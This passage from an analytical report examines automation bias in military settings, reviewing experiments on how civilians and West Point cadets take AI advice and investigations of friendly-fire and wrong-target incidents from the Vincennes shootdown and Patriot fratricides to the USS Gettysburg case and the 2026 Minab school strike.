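For a long time, the main weakness of this research was its small, mostly American samples. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants used a guide to distinguishing features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, which were partly obscured.

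After each of the ten answers, most participants received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it. The researchers randomly assigned which description a participant saw and whether the advice was right. Participants in a ninth condition, the control, received no advice and could not change their answers.

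Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Those who knew least about AI were less likely to change an answer on an AI's advice than those who knew a little. On an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, the estimated probability of changing rose from 20 per cent at the bottom to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as showing that novices were averse to AI, people with a little knowledge showed automation bias, and the well informed judged better when to rely on AI.

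The curve shows when participants changed their answers, which is not always an error. Someone who abandons a wrong answer on good advice is using the machine well. An appendix gives better evidence by considering only switches from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Among participants with poor practice scores, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to 0.86, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

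A larger problem is that the participants could hardly do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Most of the variation in their scores was probably luck too. If everyone had had the same 53 per cent chance of getting each answer right, the variance would have been about 85 per cent of what it was. People with perfect practice scores later changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who had got everything wrong. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, and it works for that purpose. The difference suggests that a lucky start can make people less willing to listen to a machine, whether or not they have any skill.

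A person who is guessing can reasonably accept advice from a machine that has been tested extensively. It is less clearly reasonable for a trained analyst to give up a well-founded judgment because a machine disagrees. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task. They and a colleague tested that assumption three years later.

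### The West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who go on to become Army officers. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

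Kahn and colleagues limited their main analysis to AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the visible features against the guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians and about equally prone to algorithm aversion.

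The same paper gives a second pair of rates for following wrong advice, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. They are about double the first pair because the two pairs have different denominators, not because of the adjustments.

The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds in total. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have had it. The 3.9 per cent has a denominator of 516, which means that it includes rounds with correct advice. Cadets could have followed wrong advice in only about half of the rounds counted.

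| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times a participant followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of the half with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Model's estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher figures are more useful. When the AI was wrong, about one cadet in twelve followed it, compared with more than one civilian in six. The cadets' rate is still less than half the civilians', but it is based on only 20 errors, and the model's 95 per cent confidence interval for it is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

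The figures for rejecting correct advice have a worse problem. Halving the denominator in the same way gives rejection rates of 89 per cent for cadets and 90 per cent for civilians. Few people distrust machines that much, so Kahn and colleagues probably counted a rejection whenever a participant did not switch to the advised answer, even if the participant had already given that answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and moved on would then count as averse to algorithms. The paper mentions a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer, but such a filter would have left only about half as many trials.

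The result changes after a rough adjustment for how often each group's first answer was wrong. During practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate, cadets started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the trials with correct advice, and civilians in about 382. The published counts imply that cadets switched to the correct answer about 29 times and civilians about 78 times, so cadets accepted a correction they needed about half the time and civilians about a fifth of the time. This estimate is crude because time pressure probably made first answers worse than in practice and because the exact number of trials with correct advice is unknown. But the cadets may well have been better than the civilians at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice, and the published comparison could not have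 detected this.

Refusing this advice may not have been a mistake. The advice was right half the time by design, so a cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time would have done best to ignore all of it, though the participants had no way of knowing this.

Participants were told how well the adviser had been tested but could not see its record. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it had not, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but the tested adviser was no more accurate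 than the untested one. The cadets were responding to its reputation, as the theory predicts when people cannot see a machine's record.

Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, while civilians switched in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent respectively. The experiment may therefore have measured how readily people take advice from anyone, more than any special deference to machines.

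### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets scored higher than civilians on every measure of AI background. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

Cadets were also better at identifying the aircraft. Someone who can see that the wing tips match the guide has a reason to refuse bad advice, unlike someone who is guessing. The cadets' advantage remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. But each score is based on five answers, too few to measure a person's skill well, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

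The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task itself had not changed and does not depend on knowing about technology. Their reply covers the pictures of aircraft, but not how people respond to the words "AI algorithm", which had become much more familiar by 2025. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for country or for whatever led 236 of the 529 cadets to volunteer. Testing a sample of American students in the same month as the cadets would have removed the differences in year and country at modest cost.

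The West Point paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which is true only on a narrow definition. An earlier experiment, *Leading the Convoy*, compared how 29 special operations members, with an average age of 38, and 126 students chose a convoy's route when a human aid and an automated one disagreed. But the West Point study is much larger, and it varied whether the advice was correct. It is good evidence that these cadets were less easily misled than these civilians, but only weak evidence that training was the reason.

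### When a person and a machine beat either alone

These experiments all test whether people use advice well. A commander might instead want to know whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments that measured the performance of the person, the machine and the pair. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate results.

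On average, pairs of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners, by about 0.23 of a standard deviation. Working together tended to improve on the better partner's results when that partner was the person, and to worsen them when it was the AI. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73 per cent accurate, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's help 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

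The hidden-soldier experiment fits this pattern. On the rates in the table, students improved on the results of the two weaker programs but worsened those of the best one. The pattern may arise because people who know a subject well can also tell when the machine is wrong. Presumably the birdwatchers could see which of the AI's answers were silly and the readers of hotel reviews could not.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, while tasks where they created something, such as text, tended to show gains. Labelling trucks and vetting targets belong to the first group and drafting an intelligence summary to the second, although a reader who acts on the summary needs it to be accurate as well as readable. The experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. As models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and human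 involvement tended to make the results worse when the AI outperformed people.

This doesn't mean armed forces should remove the people. Law or policy doesn't allow the machine to act alone in many military decisions, so the relevant comparison is between human-machine pairs and people alone, and the pairs did better. An average across tasks involving hotel reviews and birds also leaves out much of the purpose of a human check. If a machine makes one error in a thousand but that error is identifying a school as a target, a reviewer who catches it may justify many needless corrections elsewhere.

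How people and machines combine their answers also matters. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research covering more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because the two made different errors. The doctors and models diagnosed the cases separately, and the researchers then pooled the answers. Each answer was independent evidence because no doctor started from a model's opinion.

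### From a ten-second task to an analyst's job

The port detector in the earlier example produced 495 false alerts. If reviewers followed wrong labels as often as the cadets did, 41 of those alerts would get through, and at the civilians' rate 90 would. Both figures are lower than the 99 that got through careful review in that example, but it would be a mistake to plan on either.

The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An analyst who opens an image with a box already drawn around a "missile transporter" has no chance to judge it independently first. If Dzindolet and colleagues are right about the effect of order, the analyst will follow more wrong labels than the cadets did. The main West Point analysis also left out the harder rounds, in which a vital feature was hidden and nobody could check the advice by eye. Excluding them was reasonable for measuring mistakes, but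 analysts routinely work with blurred images of vehicles half covered by a tarpaulin. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds.

Half the advice in these surveys was wrong. A fielded system would probably be more accurate than that in some places and far less accurate in others, as the vehicle park and the port show. Its users would have months to form habits, whereas ten trials are too few for complacency to develop or skill to fade. The experiments also do not compare people who once did the task by hand with people who have only ever supervised a machine, so they do not test the prediction about lost skills.

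The experiments also did not test errors of omission directly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The slide experiment came closer, since the program sometimes announced "absent" when a soldier was there. But an explicit "absent" at least prompts a second look, while a detector that gives no alert does not.

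The time limit may matter less than it seems to. Judging a single picture quickly is a fair model of part of the job for a reviewer with a long queue of folders or alerts, but a poor one for an analyst who spends a week on one warehouse, mainly because that analyst can gather more information. Participants had only a picture, a guide and a piece of advice, and could not request earlier images or call someone who knows the site.

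The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the survey can establish cause and effect within its own conditions. The words "extensive testing" made cadets more willing to switch, and there is no obvious reason why they would have no effect on a major. The size of the effect could differ in real intelligence work, however, because the participants had no orders to clear a queue by morning and no commander hoping to find depots. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even if no individual is biased. Accountability could also make an analyst more careful than a student with a few bonus points at stake, or it could make agreeing with the machine safer for the analyst's career.

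## Investigations of air defence accidents: Vincennes, Patriot and later cases

Accident investigators can study conditions that experiments have to leave out, such as trained crews, standing orders and people who think they are about to die. In air defence, they can often compare the radar recording with what the crew believed. In three American cases, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Army Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024.

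### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time, 27 minutes behind schedule, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighter jets. About seven minutes later, two missiles from Vincennes hit the airliner, killing some 290 people.

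Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and reported his findings in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapon-control system. The table compares some of the recorded data with what the crew reported at the time or recalled later. Times are in GMT, three and a half hours behind local time, and distances are in nautical miles.

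| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new track 47 miles away, sending IFF code 6760 in Mode III, which airliners use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | The identification supervisor reports a military code, Mode II 1100, and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that an F-14 is approaching; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
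| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | One operator recalls a descent beginning between 25 and 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, climbing | Reports of falling altitude begin soon after the 15-mile point |
| 06:54 | Missile launch at 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Several recall 7,000 to 8,000 feet, and one recalls 445 knots and descending |

Fogarty's explanation of why the airliner was reported as an F-14 is fairly convincing. IFF replies appeared both on the main tracks and on a separate indicator, which covered only a patch of sky its operator chose. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved with it, but the patch stayed over the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and unusual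 atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship. The supervisor took this signal for the airliner's reply.

The altitude error is harder to explain. Crew members had correctly reported a rising altitude in their radio warnings, from 4,000 feet in the first warning to 10,000 feet when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to call out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure an attack is coming may unconsciously fit the data to that belief. Fogarty also suggests that the coordinator may have confused altitude with range on his readout, or called out falling ranges that others heard as altitudes. The evidence is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

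Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, though the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. The officer advising Captain Rogers on air threats also accepted the report. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, wrote that a glance at the readout on the officer's console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Rogers was following the boats on a large screen that could not show live altitude. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

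The tapes revealed errors in memory as well as in reports. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was its height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The Pentagon's first public account had the airliner diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, but it was climbing and inside the corridor. The tapes did not preserve the console actions of Rogers and his two closest advisers, so nobody can say for certain what was on their screens.

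### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

Some writers describe the Vincennes shootdown as a case of a crew overruling a correct system. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study of how individuals, designs and organisations encourage over-reliance on automation, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off.

The Navy's report supports the claim that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but not the claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. Its radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. An operator applied the label "unknown, assumed enemy", apparently under a standing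 procedure, and there was no "civilian" label for anyone to overrule. Aegis held an accurate altitude, speed and IFF code, from which the crew could have made a correct judgment.

The data were also ambiguous. A Mode III code suits an airliner, but any military aircraft can send one, and Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes and flown along airline routes. Much of the evidence that worried Rogers was just as weak. The aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings, but Fogarty thought its pilots were probably not listening to the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The ship detected no radar signal from the aircraft, which fitted both an F-14 with its radar off and, that morning, the Airbus. In the earlier odds calculation, each such item would multiply the odds by a number close to one, so even a long list of them would change the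 odds little.

The Vincennes crew wrongly believed that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military code. Either one, if true, would have been much stronger evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

Senior officers disagreed about whether those errors changed the outcome. Crowe thought they probably did not, because even without the F-14 report the contact would have stayed "assumed hostile" and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

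The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Some of them took it for a regular commercial flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat, partly because of its course and because there were no radar signals from it. Sides is the closest thing to a control group in this case, but the comparison is weak because the airliner was not heading for Sides and Sides was not in a gunfight.

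Kahn and colleagues classify the accident as a case of bias against automation, which seems only half right. The crew gave too much weight to one machine reading, the stray IFF reply, and too little to another, the altitude. In both cases, most of those involved heard the information from a colleague. Calling the second error distrust of Aegis would require evidence that somebody read the rising altitude and refused to believe it, but Crist criticised the air-threat adviser for never checking.

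### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to handle each step, and the Army came out of the war trusting it.

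On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery treated this as an attack on itself and fired in self-defence, as the rules permitted, killing both of the Tornado's crew. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) records that two days later a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, whose pilot misidentified the radar and fired a missile at it, injuring nobody.

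After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. This in effect put a human back in the loop, because no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says that radar interference produced the track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and only standby status had kept them from firing. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

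The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, one spoken order moved the system from level 5, where it acts only if a human approves, to level 6, where it acts unless a human vetoes, and the person who gave the order seems not to have noticed the change. A rule that a human must approve each shot is of little use if the human does not know which action counts as approval.

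Accounts of the two shootdowns do not entirely agree. An earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), states that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which suggests that the radar detected the aircraft but the system mislabelled it. In the later account, the track matched no object. The difference matters for prevention because better identification of aircraft might correct a wrong label but would hardly help a crew whose screen shows a missile where there is nothing.

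Sources also disagree about which mode Patriot was in. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents it was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot, while Bertuccelli reports a belief that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the semi-automatic case can only be the Tornado. The Patriot crew in that case would have had a human in the loop in the strict sense, and that person would have approved the system's mistake.

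### Two in eleven

Writers often cite the finding that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the invasion were fratricides. The figure covers American units. Of their 11 engagements, nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two were fratricides.

Eleven engagements is a very small sample. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for two accidents in eleven runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, and one accident fewer would have made the rate 10 per cent. The interval also assumes that the engagements were independent and took place under the same conditions, but units changed their procedure after the Tornado was shot down.

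The rate also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had shot down 90 ballistic missiles instead of nine, the same two accidents would have made up about 2 per cent of engagements, even if the system and its crews had treated friendly aircraft no better. The share of friendly flights that Patriot engaged would be more useful to a pilot. If Patriot radars had tracked a hypothetical 10,000 such flights, two shootdowns would be one in 5,000.

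The record is still not reassuring, because both aircraft that American Patriot units shot down in the war were friendly. As with the detector at the port, most alerts about aircraft are likely to be wrong when nearly everything in the air is friendly.

After the second fratricide, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in the invasion, so the absence of further accidents is not evidence that anyone had fixed the cause.

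### Hawley's two causes

The general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's team how such accidents had become almost inevitable. The team found two main causes.

It called the first *undisciplined automation*. Designers had automated whatever they could without working out what this would leave for people to do, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it. Patriot is a documented case of the problem of leftover tasks that Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but according to Hawley, operator training and tactics did not reflect this.

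The second was automation bias. Patriot's culture encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Crews trained largely on drills with a set answer, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry found the system "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley stresses in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and puts most of the blame on decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

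The two causes fit the theory of trust rather well. Lee and See would expect people who cannot see a machine's error record to rely on its reputation, and Patriot had a strong one from 1991. The causes do not fit the two accidents equally well. Trust in a wrong classification could explain the Tornado shootdown. In the F/A-18 case, the commanders had shown some distrust by putting the launchers on standby, and the immediate problem was confusion about the mode. Undisciplined automation explains this case better, because the design gave people few ways to influence an engagement other than letting it run or stopping it.

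Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Literally, this means that such a crew stops none of the machine's errors. Nobody has measured that for Patriot, and two accidents cannot establish it, because investigations of shootdowns start with cases in which the crew failed to stop the error. The claim is still sound as a warning, because a crew that doesn't know how the system fails has no particular reason to refuse any one of its recommendations. Counting such a crew as a safeguard overstates how safe the system is.

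By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. He wrote that it may in many respects be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The Army changed its training and added checks after 2003, but Hawley's doubts suggest that training may be necessary and still not be enough.

### The Navy's way and the Army's

Kahn and colleagues compare how the Navy has used Aegis and the Army has used Patriot, two systems with similar capabilities. The Navy lets an Aegis crew switch on separate rules for querying IFF, labelling tracks, flagging threats for a person to engage, and firing unless somebody intervenes. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Kahn and colleagues conclude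 that the Navy tended to favour human decisions and the Army the machine's, and that both approaches can fail.

The comparison helps separate the equipment from the way people use it. A defence ministry that describes only what a system can do has not explained how a crew will use it in practice. But part of the evidence for the Navy's caution is a training manual from 1991, three years after Vincennes, so it cannot show how the Navy trained that crew. Under the same manual, sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and it gives no correct IFF response. Such a rule can settle much of a decision in advance, even when the decision is left to people. This default comes close to the label the operator gave Iran Air 655.

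The two services also faced different threats. A ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond, which is the reason given in the Army's guidance for its default. Waiting for a person to decide could then lead to more deaths than it prevents. Nobody can say which approach was safer, because the comparison rests on one Aegis accident from 1988 and two Patriot accidents from 2003, with no count of the engagements that each service's crews handled correctly.

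### Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American aircraft had just struck Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The crew of one jet ejected before the first missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

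The Navy published its investigation a year later with many of the conclusions blacked out. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the trouble began in planning, when some units did not receive a briefing on the carrier aircraft's role in air defence. Link 16, the data network that shows ships and aircraft the positions of friendly forces, went down for about three hours that evening. A late change sent up more aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. People on the cruiser came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

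The IFF system had also been failing on and off for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation at length, says that the people on watch did not know it was down. They mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shots, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems.

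An invented example shows how much it matters whether a crew knows its IFF is faulty. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 98 per cent of friendly aircraft and from no enemy. Silence is then 50 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If the odds that a contact is hostile start at 1 to 10, silence raises them to 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent. If a fault loses half of the friendly replies, friends are silent 51 per cent of the time, so silence only about doubles the odds, and the probability is 16 per cent. A crew that knows about the fault should keep trying to identify the contact, but a crew that doesn't will still put the probability at 83 per cent, even if it reasons correctly from what it has been told.

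Calibrated trust therefore requires up-to-date information about the machine's condition as well as long experience with it. A general lesson that IFF sometimes fails, such as the one in the 1991 manual, could not have given Gettysburg's crew that information. Other ships had the same fault. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the accident.

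The people who might have caught the error also had little practice working together. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. After Gettysburg fired the first missile, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a supposed enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order could have kept the second aircrew out of danger only if it had come almost immediately.

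The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), leaves out much of the equipment's role and does not mention IFF or Link 16. It blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The passages in TWZ suggest a need to repair the equipment and tell the watch when it is broken, but a reader of this summary would probably recommend more exercises.

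### Verdicts and missing counts

The Navy judged the two cruiser captains by different standards. Fogarty found that Rogers acted prudently on the information he used, much of it wrong, and recommended no discipline for anyone. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him and found it "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy relieved him of command. If Fogarty had used the second standard, the rising altitude shown on the consoles would have counted heavily against Rogers. The Navy may have come to expect more of its captains over 36 years, or it may be easier to fault a captain whose ship hit an American jet. Either way, the facts recorded in these reports are better evidence than the verdicts.

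Knowing the outcome also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Army's board wanted to reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley regards this as hindsight because the director, unlike the board, did not know there was an aircraft to save.

Hawley's own explanation is less open to that objection. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning that the Army would have trouble with automated air defence, and a member of the 2003 investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened. This is some evidence for his explanation, but the story comes from Hawley himself, and he predicted a kind of accident without estimating how often it would occur.

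Investigations are worst at showing how often a fault leads to an accident. If investigators find undertrained crews in nine out of ten accidents, but nine out of ten crews are undertrained anyway, the finding is no evidence of whether training prevents accidents. Investigators would also have to study uneventful nights, which boards of inquiry don't do. Gettysburg's IFF had failed on other nights without a shootdown. By the time of the accident, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times, and TWZ quotes an officer as saying that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. Crews must have made many correct identifications in that time, some presumably despite the same faults.

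The Vincennes report gives some of the figures needed for such a count. In the month before the accident, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew with that experience had some reason to expect that an aircraft it challenged would be military. But the figures don't show what the crews first took each aircraft to be, or how often they changed their minds.

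The Army was better placed to count both correct and incorrect classifications, because in its tests of Patriot before 2003 it could know what each track really was. Those tests had already revealed the misclassifications, but the crews who went to Iraq still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

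## Investigations of strikes on wrong targets: Belgrade to Minab

Staff who plan a strike on a building usually have far more time than an air defence crew. Yet official inquiries into four American strikes between 1999 and 2021 describe errors that remained after hours or weeks of preparation. In a fifth case, a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026, investigators reportedly listed reliance on AI among the causes.

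### Four earlier strikes

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July. An officer had the agency's street address but no map showing the building, so the officer estimated its position from the house numbers on parallel streets and picked the wrong building. Reviewers then checked the target against databases that still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996.

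The error in Belgrade was in the database. Extra reviewers did not catch it because they all consulted versions of the same old address for the embassy. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, but nobody asked them. One intelligence officer suspected that the procurement agency was elsewhere and telephoned colleagues before the raid, but the calls did not stop it.

Before a strike in Uruzgan, a province of Afghanistan, communication by chat message broke down. On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone followed three vehicles that American special forces feared were about to attack them. The crew flew the drone from Nevada, while video analysts in Florida watched the same pictures and sent messages describing what they saw. The analysts reported children, but the crew doubted it, and the commander on the ground heard only about adolescents. Helicopters then destroyed the convoy, killing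 up to 23 civilians. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's inquiry, found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not hostile.

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The military confirmed 30 deaths, and the charity counted 42. According to US Central Command, the crew had the right coordinates for a building that the Taliban had seized. But the aircraft had moved away from a suspected missile threat, and from its new position the coordinates led the sights to an open field. The crew then looked for the nearest large building that matched a verbal description and identified the hospital as the target.

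When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the target coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description of the target. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had a no-strike list that included the hospital but did not notice the match. They might have noticed it with more time, but a computer could have compared the coordinates almost instantly.

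The team behind the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul believed early on that it had found a threat and interpreted later evidence to fit. Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, analysts were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that might carry another bomb. Drones followed one for about eight hours. A missile then killed its driver, who worked for an American aid group, and nine other people, including seven children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and communication failures. He said the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer could easily miss the child in real time.

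### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264. Counts of the dead range from 156, the local prosecutor's final count, to 182, reported by Iranian state media. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down the prosecutor's count into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and three others, one of them an unborn child. The state media count consists of 168 children and 14 adults.

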